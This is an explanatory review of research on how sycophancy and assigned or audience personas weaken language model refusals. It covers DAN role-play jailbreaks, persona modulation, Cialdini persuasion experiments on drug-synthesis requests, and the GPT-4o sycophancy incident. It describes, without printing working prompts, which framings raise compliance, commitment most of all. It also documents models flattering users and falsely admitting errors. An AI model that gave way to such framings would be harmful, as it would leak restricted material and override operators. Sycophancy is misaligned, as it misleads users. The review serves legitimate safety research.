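# Sycophancy-Based and Persona-Based Manipulation of Language Model Safeguards

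## Model safeguards and the two kinds of manipulation

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their developers train them to decline certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or violence, and users have looked for ways around these refusals since ChatGPT went online in November 2022. Some methods take technical skill, but two need only ordinary language. In the first, the user puts social pressure on the model through praise, insistence or a show of authority. This exploits *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to side with, please or defer to the user at the expense of accuracy or its own rules. In the second, the user asks the model to play a character who would not refuse. A prompt or conversation that uses either method to get output the model was trained to refuse is called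 a *jailbreak*.

It may seem odd that mere talk should have this effect on a computer program. The explanation begins with where refusal comes from.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the model learns only to predict how a text continues, using books, news articles, code and forum threads. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the resulting model to an author. One of its examples is a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, the model must keep track of what each character wants. Because it has learned from the writing of millions of people, it can write as a great many characters. A *persona* is the character whose voice and dispositions a given reply expresses.

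A model fresh from pretraining can already pass for a crude assistant. Someone has only to lay out the input as a dialogue between a user and a helpful "Assistant", and let the model fill in the Assistant's lines. The second stage, *post-training*, makes this dependable. Developers run the model through many such dialogues and adjust it until the Assistant's lines come out as they prefer. A standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF): people compare replies, a second model learns to predict which ones they favour, and training then rewards the chat model for replies that the second model scores highly. Developers instil refusal with the same tools, by rewarding replies that decline the wrong sort of request. (People also tend to favour replies that agree with them, which is one suspected source of sycophancy.)

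Training produces the *Assistant persona*, the helpful, rule-keeping character that the model plays by default. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes the character it is aiming for in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a long document used directly in Claude's training. Its preface acknowledges that the model's behaviour might not always match that description. Such a gap would be unsurprising, because AI assistants are "grown" and not programmed like normal software, according to *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's summary for general readers. No line of code forbids an answer, so trained refusal is a disposition that can vary with circumstances.

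Marks and colleagues go further, proposing that post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many learned in pretraining, and that the others remain available. They say they do not know how complete this account is. If it is even roughly right, refusal is a trait of the Assistant more than of the model as a whole, and there are two obvious ways to get past it. A user can manipulate the Assistant so that its readiness to oblige outweighs its rules, or get the model to adopt a different character.

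### The layers of safeguard

Trained refusal is only one safeguard against disallowed answers. Most people use language models through a company's product, and that company, called the operator, writes a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A bank's system prompt might restrict the model to questions about banking.

Operators and users sometimes want different things, so the model needs a ranking of instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the ranking OpenAI trains towards, called the chain of command. Every instruction has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the higher one. Hard rules, mostly prohibitions on serious harm, are at the top, and neither operators nor users can override them. Defaults, including the norm against sycophancy, rank below these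 rules and hold until someone with the authority to do so changes them. *Introducing the Model Spec*, OpenAI's announcement of the first version, gives the example of a maths tutor whose operator has told it not to give a ninth-grade pupil the answers. The pupil wants them, but the operator's instruction takes precedence. In the Spec's October edition, OpenAI (2025) wrote that in hard cases the model should obey operators and users except where a request falls into specific categories that require a refusal or a safe partial answer.

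The remaining layer is outside the model. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the safety training built into a model from external safeguards, which detect and block inputs or outputs in forbidden categories. These safeguards are usually *classifiers*, smaller programs that sort text into categories. OpenAI uses the term "defense in depth" for the idea that one layer may catch what another misses.

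Social pressure and role-play affect some of these layers more than others. Trained refusal and the system prompt both work through the model's own processing of the conversation, so anything that changes how the model interprets the conversation can weaken both at once. A classifier takes no part in the conversation, so flattery doesn't work on it, but it can still misclassify what it reads.

### One request, five framings

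Suppose a shop runs a chat assistant on its website. The system prompt contains a staff discount code and an instruction not to give it to customers. A customer who wants the code can ask for it in several ways.

| Form | What the customer writes | What the framing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Asks for the code | Nothing |
| Pressure to please | Praises the assistant at length, says a refusal would be a sad end to a lovely chat, and asks for the code | How unwelcome a refusal would be |
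| Claimed identity | Says that he or she manages the shop, and asks for the code | Who appears to be asking |
| Assigned persona | Tells the assistant to play a generous shopkeeper who gives codes to everyone, and asks the shopkeeper for the code | Who appears to be answering |
| Audience persona | Asks for a leaflet, written for students on a tight budget, with the code in it | Who appears to be reading |

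The customer wants the same discount code each time, and the shop's instruction has not changed. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) calls the bare request the *clean prompt* and the same request with something added the *wrapped prompt*. In one harmless example, the clean prompt asks for the sum of two and two, and the wrapped prompt adds that the user likes a particular wrong answer. A model that answers only the clean prompt correctly has responded to the added text. The paper treats sycophancy and jailbreaks as different problems but the same general type of failure, in which an irrelevant cue changes the reply.

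The framings are easy to run together, and studies of one often turn up as evidence about another.

A user's pressure to please works because of sycophancy, a tendency in the model itself. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines the sycophantic trait as putting user satisfaction first, through praise and agreement, and telling users "what they want to hear". A model can be sycophantic even when the user isn't trying to manipulate it. For example, a customer might mention in passing that a shop surely closes at nine, and the model might agree even though the shop closes at eight. Much of the research concerns factual errors of this sort, and separate evidence is needed to establish whether a model that gives way on facts will also give way on a rule.

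A claimed identity differs from plain pressure because, if true, it could be a good reason to comply. The manager may be entitled to the code, but a chat assistant usually has only the customer's word for who they are. Models can recognise this. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) presented five models (ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen, Mistral and Llama) with a user who claimed to be one of their developers, and none accepted the unsupported claim. Abbas and Xu also separate who the user is from what the user may obtain. The shop would do well to separate them too, since a real manager can look up the code in the office.

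Still, a claimed identity can influence a model without serving as a credential. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical sycophancy, attributes the same false health claim to four kinds of speaker: a layperson who read it online, a medical student, a nurse practitioner and a board-certified physician. None of them asks for special access, so if the model accepts the claim more readily from the physician, the speaker's rank is affecting its answer to a question of fact. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) cites several studies in which authority suggested by a user's role made models more sycophantic. Claimed identity and social pressure can therefore overlap, as they may when the customer claims to be the manager.

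A user who assigns the model a persona makes no claim about themselves and need not be pleasant. *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi et al., 2023) describes the method as steering a model into a personality that is likely to comply with harmful instructions. In *PersonaHate* (2026), persona-based prompts lowered the refusal rates of all three models tested. Defending against this method is difficult because role-play is a normal and legitimate use of a chat model, and some roles are supposed to change the rules. OpenAI's Model Spec (April 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a realistic pirate, which implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. A model has to let the pirate swear and stop the shopkeeper from giving away the code. Both requests arrive as instructions to stay in character, but the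 rules they would break differ in authority.

People most often overlook the audience persona, and the word "persona" in a study's title may refer only to it. It describes an intended reader and does not change the user or the model. Zugecova, Macko and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation*, asked six models for news articles built on known falsehoods, with no audience, with an audience named, and with an audience named and described. Asking for a personalised article reduced refusals. Leite, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study*, repeated the idea on a much larger scale, with eight models, four languages, 324 false narratives and 150 reader profiles made up of country, generation and political leaning. Adding a profile generally raised the jailbreak rate, by up to ten percentage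 points, with Llama the only exception. These results are a little harder to interpret than the others because changing the audience also changes the request somewhat. An article for pensioners is a different article, and the models may have been responding to what now looked like an ordinary copywriting job.

### Measuring success

Most jailbreak experiments report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which a judge rules that the model gave the disallowed output. Because there may be many thousands of replies to grade, the judge is often another language model, called the *judge model*. Researchers compare a sample of its rulings with human ones.

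A jailbreak's measured success rate depends heavily on the judge's standard, and also on its accuracy. Shen and colleagues count a success only if the reply answers the forbidden question, so a vague description of the topic is a failure. Shah and colleagues labelled 300 replies by hand and found that 91% of the replies their judge flagged as harmful were harmful, but that it missed about a third of the harmful replies. Their success rates are therefore underestimates. A success rate also means little without the rate for the same questions asked without a jailbreak. In the tests by Shen and colleagues, Dolly, an early open model without RLHF, answered about 86% of the forbidden questions without one.

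### From "Do Anything Now" to longer conversations

Role-play jailbreaks are nearly as old as ChatGPT. Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt-collecting websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreak prompts. The most famous family, called DAN for "Do Anything Now", first appears in their data on 8 January 2023. The prompt assigned ChatGPT the persona of another character and kept repeating that this character did not need to follow the rules.

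Variants followed within weeks. Some added a made-up special operating mode, or a fictional world where the usual rules did not apply, and the prompts grew longer. Prompts in one large later family averaged 934 tokens (word fragments), compared with 426 for the original. Amateurs did most of this work. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreak prompts, almost four in five did so only once, though 28 continued for more than a hundred days. When Shen and colleagues mapped the prompts by meaning, most of the jailbreaks landed close to innocent prompts for games and stories, so a filter that flagged all role-play would also have flagged many harmless users.

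The original DAN family stopped circulating after October 2023, and Shen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's repeated patches may be the reason. The version of ChatGPT released that November resisted most of the prompts they tried, but changing a small share of the words restored much of the effect of the strongest ones. By then, writing such prompts could be automated. Shah and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent the personas and write the prompts. They also pointed out that a model can stay in a persona once it has adopted it, which gives the user a whole conversation in character, whereas earlier attacks aimed at a single answer. They did not measure this persistence because they evaluated only the model's first reply.

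More recent studies also use longer conversations. *Why LLMs Give In* repeats its challenges over several turns, and Abbas and Xu use the bare claim of identity as the first step in a staged exchange. Longer conversations also let the framings mix. A customer can spend ten messages praising the shop's assistant, mention that he is the manager, and then propose a game about a generous shopkeeper. If the assistant then reveals the code, it is hard to tell which framing caused it to do so, so experimenters generally try to vary one at a time.

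## How a habit of agreeing with users weakens refusal

Refusing a request can disappoint a user, as can correcting a mistaken opinion. If a model has been trained to avoid disappointing people, it should do both less reliably. There is good evidence that training can reward agreement with users' opinions, but far fewer experiments test whether the habit of agreeing also weakens refusal.

### How raters' preferences reach the model

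*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account. It tested five assistants (two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) on everyday conversations. The assistants praised an argument or poem more when the user claimed to like it, and criticised it more when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%. When users challenged its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also often went along with a user who credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, even though they could name the right one when asked.

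Developers had trained all five models on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset published by Anthropic, which records the reply that a human rater preferred in each pair. GPT-4 compared the replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature raised a reply's chance of being preferred. No feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, but the raters also favoured truthful replies.

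Such preferences can reach the chat model through the *reward model*, the second model used in RLHF. The one Anthropic used for Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher in 45% of cases. Human raters without access to reference material also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

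Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider two reasons a rater might reward agreement with a falsehood. The rater may find the agreeable reply kinder, or may share the user's false belief. They conjecture that if shared belief matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who writes the question also grades the answers, but they do not test this.

More recent work suggests that the preference for agreeable replies is weaker than people often suppose. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded replies in three preference datasets for how far they validated the user. The share of comparisons in which the more validating reply won exceeded the share in which it lost by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena (a public site where people compare models)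 and 1.5 in a dataset that drew raters from five countries. Much of this difference came from cases where the user was right, so agreeing was correct. But for mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more validating reply by 23.4 points, whereas the five-country raters slightly preferred the less validating one.

### How training amplifies a small preference

A weak preference among raters can still produce a strong habit in the model. Besides rewarding high scores, RLHF penalises the chat model for drifting from the model it started as. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If training reached its ideal end point, the probability of reply *y* to prompt *x* would be

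π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Here π_ref is the starting model, r is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Each reply keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The sign ∝ means that one then rescales the results so that they add up to one. (Shapira and colleagues write the same formula with β inverted.)

Suppose replies that agree with the user receive the same reward as those that don't, plus a bonus *b*. Each agreeing reply then gains an extra factor of exp(b/β). The rescaling affects both groups equally and cancels out of their ratio, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(b/β). With b = 0.2 and β = 0.1, that factor is exp(2), or about 7.4. If a model agreed 10% of the time before training, its odds of agreeing rise from 1 to 9 to 7.4 to 9, and it now agrees about 45% of the time.

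A bonus of 0.2 is plausible. In the usual method of fitting a reward model, the gap in reward between two replies equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks one over the other, so a gap of 0.2 means that raters choose the agreeable reply 55% of the time. Sharma and colleagues estimated effects in this range for single features. However, the result is sensitive to β. If β is 0.2, the odds are multiplied by only 2.7, and the 10% becomes 23%.

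The effect of training also depends on how often the starting model agrees with the falsehood. The 7.4-fold increase in the odds takes a model from 50% agreement to 88%, but it takes one that agrees once in a thousand times to only about 0.7%.

Shapira and colleagues also prove a more general result for real rewards, which are messier than a constant bonus. Under light training, agreement with false beliefs increases if agreeing replies earn more on average than correcting ones. Under heavy training, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can increase it even if correcting replies earn more on average. The researchers took questions on which a user had pressed a wrong view, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score.

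Shapira and colleagues then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the final answer more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. This helps explain why Sharma and colleagues had found mixed effects. Some forms of sycophancy grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, while selecting replies with Claude 2's reward model reduced others. RLHF amplifies whatever its reward favours, and the reward favoured correcting the user on most of the questions that Shapira and colleagues tried.

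### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest public example of a reward going wrong is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

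The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of the user, and an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In the formula, the bonus for agreement grew relative to everything that opposed it. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback, which produced replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

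OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, as would be expected with a model that had learned to please users. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. But none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' impressions. It later called this the wrong decision, added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

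The episode is weaker evidence about refusal. Neither account reports that the updated model complied with more disallowed requests. The update presumably passed OpenAI's pre-release safety tests, which mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and could block a launch. If so, a model can become much more sycophantic without a large, obvious drop in refusals, at least when testers ask for forbidden material directly.

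OpenAI also noticed that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since tested something similar by putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the user's message and counting how often 14 models agreed when they should have objected. The rate rose for every model, by seven percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The profiles described invented people, so the figures measure how sensitive the models are, not how often this happens in ordinary use.

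Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that automated graders can add a further bias. Developers increasingly use a language model to grade replies during training against a written list of criteria. When the researchers asked a model to write criteria for "social harmony", the criteria rewarded replies that avoided contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. The researchers then trained a small Llama model on criteria that either promoted or discouraged each of 20 such values. After 1,000 steps, models trained to promote a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to discourage it. The gap was small but still growing, and the researchers had chosen the values because they were likely to produce it. With randomly chosen values, the effect went in either direction.

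### Agreement before RLHF

RLHF cannot be the whole explanation, because in the formula it multiplies probabilities that earlier training supplied. Sharma and colleagues saw sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reported that Flan-PaLM-8B, a model tuned to follow instructions, repeated users' opinions 26% more often than its base model.

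Researchers can trace how the habit of agreeing with users develops because some developers publish copies of a model saved during training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examined three openly documented model families and concluded that sycophancy arises mainly in pretraining and in supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns to imitate sample replies. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) studied 741 saved copies from 30 lines of development. They gave each copy a short moral story, inserted a verdict as if the model had already given it, and had the user either disagree or make a neutral remark. They measured how much more often the model abandoned the verdict after disagreement than after a neutral remark.

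Most of the 30 lines already tended to yield before post-training, but the tendency appeared at different points. At the end of the first stage of pretraining for OLMo-3 7B, an open model, disagreement raised the chance of a reversal by 24 percentage points. Two thousand steps later, after the developers had begun to mix in texts that contained instructions, the increase was 59 points. In Apertus 8B, another open model, this effect was small until supervised fine-tuning, when it rose from 10 points to 27. Post-training as a whole strengthened the effect in some models and weakened it in others, typically by about 11 points.

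Post-training had a clearer effect on *which* questions a model yielded on, and two models built on the same base could yield on quite different ones. A model's average sycophancy score is therefore a poor guide to where it will yield, which matters for safeguards because a manipulator needs only one weak spot.

Part of the disagreement over RLHF may come from how researchers measure its effect. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that the rate at which a model changes its answers depends both on how strongly the user's claim pulls it and on how firmly it held the answer. The paper finds that post-training changes the firmness far more than the pull. In the arithmetic above, too, a pull that shifts an uncertain model substantially hardly moves a confident one.

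### From mistaken opinions to refused requests

The reward formula suggests how a tendency to agree could weaken a safeguard. Suppose a starting model complies with some forbidden request half the time, and safety training adds a reward of 0.5 for refusing. With β at 0.1, the trained model complies about 0.7% of the time. If compliance also earns the agreement bonus of 0.2, the reward for refusing is still larger, but the model complies about 4.7% of the time, roughly seven times as often. A user who asks repeatedly would soon notice the difference. If raters favored agreement most when a user sounded upset or invested, the model will have learned to agree most readily in those conversations, which a manipulator can imitate.

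These numbers are only an illustration, and the same bonus may not apply to both cases. Sharma and colleagues report that, for Claude 2, people judged which replies were helpful and an AI system judged which were harmless. People's preference for agreeable answers may therefore not have affected the harmlessness judgements.

Another argument for a common weakness builds on the view of Irpan and colleagues that sycophancy and jailbreaks are both responses to irrelevant cues. They tested a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. As the model read each prompt, they replaced its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text, with those it had produced for the same prompt without the suggestion. The share of questions on which it avoided the sycophantic answer rose from 49% to 86%. The suggestion had evidently been acting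 through the model's internal representation of the question, and a role-play wrapper might act in the same way.

This does not show that the two failures have one cause. Irpan and colleagues used separate training data for each, and two training methods worked equally well against sycophancy but not against jailbreaks. Even if both failures reflect a general weakness, training against one may do nothing about the other.

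*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) defines a reply as sycophantic only if the user has given some cue, the reply moves towards it, and the reply becomes less truthful or less independent in judgement as a result. This definition usefully separates sycophancy from warmth and justified agreement, but it is harder to apply when a model breaks a rule. If the shop's assistant reveals the staff discount code to a customer who has praised it, the assistant has given way on a rule but may not have endorsed anything false.

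### One tendency or several

Several studies suggest that sycophancy is not a single trait, so measuring it on opinions may not predict how a model handles rules. Some look for *directions*, lines in the space of activations along which one behaviour varies. Adding or removing a direction while the model runs, known as *steering*, can strengthen or weaken that behaviour. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found distinct directions for sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement. They could steer each without affecting the others, so a model that has stopped flattering users may still give in to them.

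Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide sycophancy by apparent motive. They gave a Gemma-2 model 948 situations involving social pressure and used system prompts to make it agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. The replies looked similar, and a classifier that saw only the text identified the type 57.8% of the time. A simple classifier that used the model's activations identified it every time. Because the system prompts might have caused the differences in activations, the researchers also ran the situations without them. The classifier was then right 96.7% of the time.

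The same study also suggests that the three types are variants of a shared tendency rather than unrelated behaviours. They shared a dominant direction, differed only in smaller components, and relied largely on the same attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. Adding the directions for approval-seeking to a neutral run reproduced nearly all of that behaviour, but removing a type's directions from a sycophantic run changed the output by less than 7%. The model evidently had other ways to produce the same agreement.

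The social setting can affect whether a model agrees with a user more than the opinion itself does. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on both sides of 25 topics, with one user preferring cats, for example, and another preferring dogs. When the prompt told the model that it was a friend having a casual conversation, it tended to agree with whichever side the user took on seven topics, mostly matters of taste, and its average rate of agreement on them was 93%. The rate fell to 5% under a neutral prompt and to 2% under a prompt that cast the model as an expert giving an honest assessment.

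The drop is striking, but friendliness may not explain all of it. Unlike the neutral prompt, the casual prompt also asked for a genuine opinion instead of a balanced analysis and presented the statement as the user's own view. The friend is also an assigned persona, so the experiment mixes role-play with the pressure to please.

The most useful result for safeguards is that the model rarely gave way on well-established facts. The casual-friend setting made it agree about both cats and dogs, but it still accepted clearly false claims, such as that the Earth is flat, less than 6% of the time. Buchan did not test forbidden requests. If a firmly trained refusal resembles a settled fact, friendly pressure should have little effect on it, but such pressure may sway the model on a loosely held rule, as it did on cats and dogs.

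*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) found a similar unevenness in 8,830 replies from eight versions of Google's Gemini. A judge model scored each reply from 1 (no sycophancy) to 5. Replies to users who demanded praise for their intellect or abilities averaged 3.27, while replies to requests for help with unethical plans averaged 1.72. The plans were morally ambiguous and not necessarily forbidden, so the scores don't measure refusal, but they do show that a model can readily give in to demands for praise and still be fairly firm about conduct. Even tests of sycophancy alone may rank different models as worst. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) cites a benchmark called Syco-bench, in which the correlations between four such tests were below 0.3.

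Other evidence suggests some internal link with refusal. Buchan steered the Llama model towards disagreement, which cut its agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89% but also cut its agreement with correct facts by 14%, so the steering direction was suppressing agreement in general. Buchan also cites work by Li and others in which steering for traits such as sycophancy changed the success rate of jailbreaks, by an amount that depended on how closely the steering direction lined up with the model's refusal direction. Interventions on sycophancy can therefore affect refusal, though this does not establish that the two normally vary together.

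*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) comes closest to testing directly whether sycophancy weakens refusal. The study trained models to be more or less sycophantic, checked the change on 400 prompts, and then gave the same models 296 clearly harmful requests. It counted any usable harmful help as compliance, even if it came with warnings. Sycophancy changed substantially in both directions, but refusal did not consistently change with it. This is evidence against the idea that making a model less sycophantic automatically makes it safer. The harmful requests were direct, so the results don't show what happens when a user adds flattery or insistence.

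No published study appears to have correlated sycophancy scores with jailbreak success rates across a range of models. Models differ enough in sycophancy for such a study. Celebi and colleagues found that GPT-5 adopted a supposed expert's wrong answer 4% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 80% of the time. But a correlation would be easy to misread, because developers have usually done more work on both the accuracy and the refusals of newer models, and the two could improve together without either causing the other. A more informative experiment would vary the sycophancy of a single model and give it the same forbidden requests with and without social pressure.

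## Experiments on persuasion and compliance

In large-scale experiments, researchers have given models the same forbidden requests with and without social pressure. Ordinary persuasion raises compliance, but praise, the kind of pressure closest to sycophancy, has one of the weaker effects.

### Seven principles of persuasion

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested seven principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who was one of the researchers. They used three reasoning models, which write out some working before they reply: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The forbidden request was for help making one of six regulated substances, each from a different category of drug or chemical. For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt that left it out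 but was similar in length, tone and context. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

Newer models often hedge instead of refusing or complying, so a judge model graded each reply on three levels. A reply counted as partial compliance if it gave some of the chemistry but withheld key details such as quantities, and as full compliance if it supplied them. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, reports that the headline rates include partial compliance and that people checked 70 conversations. The judge's grades correlated with those of two human raters at about 0.73. This agreement is respectable, but 70 conversations are too few to show whether the judge was more lenient towards one kind of prompt than another.

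Overall, compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. The table gives the rates for each principle and the odds ratios calculated from them.

| Principle | Cue in the persuasive prompt | Control | Persuasive | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model has already granted a milder, related request | 47% | 83% | 5.5 |
| Unity | The person asking is one of the model's own group | 23% | 45% | 2.7 |
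| Social proof | Other people commonly do the same | 57% | 76% | 2.4 |
| Authority | A recognised expert is asking | 25% | 35% | 1.6 |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% | 1.5 |
| Liking | The user praises the model | 19% | 26% | 1.5 |
| Reciprocity | The user has gone to some trouble for the model | 24% | 31% | 1.4 |

Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19. Commitment accounts for about a third of the average effect. Without it, the average rise across the other principles is about 12 percentage points, down from about 16.

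Across all the conversations pooled together, persuasive prompts raise the odds of compliance from 0.55 to 1.05, an odds ratio of about 1.9. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, reports that a persuasive prompt could "more than double the odds" of compliance. Both figures can be right, because pooling groups with very different baselines pulls an odds ratio towards one. A statistical model that compares each persuasive prompt with its own control avoids this. Averaging the seven odds ratios in the table on a logarithmic scale gives 2.1, even before adjusting for differences between models and substances.

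The study tested only one pair of wordings for each principle, so its results are less general than the number of conversations suggests. Running one prompt 500 times gives a precise estimate of how a model responds to that prompt, but a differently worded appeal to authority, for example, might have worked much better or worse. Meincke and colleagues say that effect sizes varied substantially with the wording, and they warn against using the results to rank the principles.

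### A larger effect in the pilot

A preliminary study had found a much larger effect. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, an older model without a reasoning step, either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. They ran 28,000 conversations, 1,000 for each combination of request, persuasion principle and prompt, and a judge model recorded whether GPT-4o mini had complied or not. Persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%, an odds ratio of about 5.2.

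Although both studies start from a baseline of about a third, this is not enough to conclude that newer models are less than half as persuadable, because the baselines are averages over different requests and the researchers also changed the prompts and the grading. They suggest that the drop is partly because an insult is an easier request. The pilot's figures do not support this, since persuasion raised compliance by 39 points for the insult and 38 for the drug. When the team repeated the pilot on the same model with three more insults and two more drugs, the new set of requests was enough to shrink the average effect by about a quarter, to 28 points.

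The change of prompts probably made the newer models look more persuadable. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, they tend to do the opposite, and compliance falls sharply. The researchers therefore made their cues less conspicuous, for instance by mentioning a deadline only in passing. Because persuasion researchers had adapted the prompts to the models, the 16-point rise is a better guide to what a persistent manipulator could achieve than to what a casual user could achieve with some flattery.

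In the pilot, compliance also varied widely with the choice of control prompt. For the drug request, it ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% across the seven controls. GPT-4o mini nearly always refused the bare question but nearly always answered when the same question followed a friendly preamble that contained no praise of the model. The difference between these two controls is as large as the largest persuasion effect in the study. For the insult, compliance ranged from 2% to 90% across the controls. A matched pair of prompts can isolate the effect of one cue, but in these experiments the words shared by both prompts often affected compliance more than the cue did.

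### Agreement or consistency

The same problem affects the 2026 study and complicates the result for praise. In the published examples, the control for commitment is the clean prompt, which is just the bare request. If those examples are typical, the models complied with the clean prompt 47% of the time. They complied less often with the persuasive prompts for liking, reciprocity, authority and unity, at rates between 26% and 45%. The scene-setting in these prompts seems to have made the models more likely to refuse, and the persuasive cue seems to have offset only part of that effect.

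Much of that scene-setting was role-play. For four of the seven principles, both prompts cast the model as a student. For authority and unity, the persuasion was part of the story, in which either a stranger or someone important to the student asked the question. The student role could itself raise baseline compliance, because it is a junior role, and Burton (2026), in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, reports that AI systems of lower status were more likely to follow harmful requests in simulated conversations. But three of the four controls with a student role had compliance rates of 19% to 25%, well below the clean prompt. The fourth, for social proof, reached 57%, but it also described the topic as common in university teaching. The researchers would need to run each pair of prompts again without the role to isolate its effect.

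The weak effect of praise is therefore only modest evidence against sycophancy as an explanation, because the models may respond to praise from a user who has not also put them in a story. The test of reciprocity has a similar limitation. In both versions the user had already given the model something useful, and in the persuasive version the user only added that it had taken more effort. The seven-point rise is the effect of that claim, and the effect of the gift itself is unknown.

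Commitment is harder to explain as sycophancy. Suppose a customer of the online shop first asks its assistant for the public discount code, which it may give, and then for the staff code. The customer hasn't praised the assistant or hinted that a refusal would hurt, but the conversation now contains an example of the assistant handing over a code. Cialdini explains the principle in humans by their desire to act consistently with positions they have taken. A language model doesn't need this desire to comply. It continues a dialogue in which the Assistant has just answered a similar question, so another answer is more likely to follow.

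In the reciprocity prompts, the user supplied the kind of material that the model itself had produced in the commitment prompts. The model complied with 31% of the reciprocity prompts and 83% of the commitment prompts. The prompts differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that compliance depends partly on who supplied the material.

However, models' tendency to stay consistent with their earlier replies cannot be very strong in general. Claude 1.3 and the models that Huang and Cai studied often abandoned answers that were, or appeared to be, their own when a user objected. Earlier replies seem to guide a model's later ones, but much less when the user objects to them. Starting a conversation with a refusal could help separate this tendency from the tendency to please the user. If earlier replies guide later ones, the model should then refuse more often, which a tendency to please the user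 would not predict.

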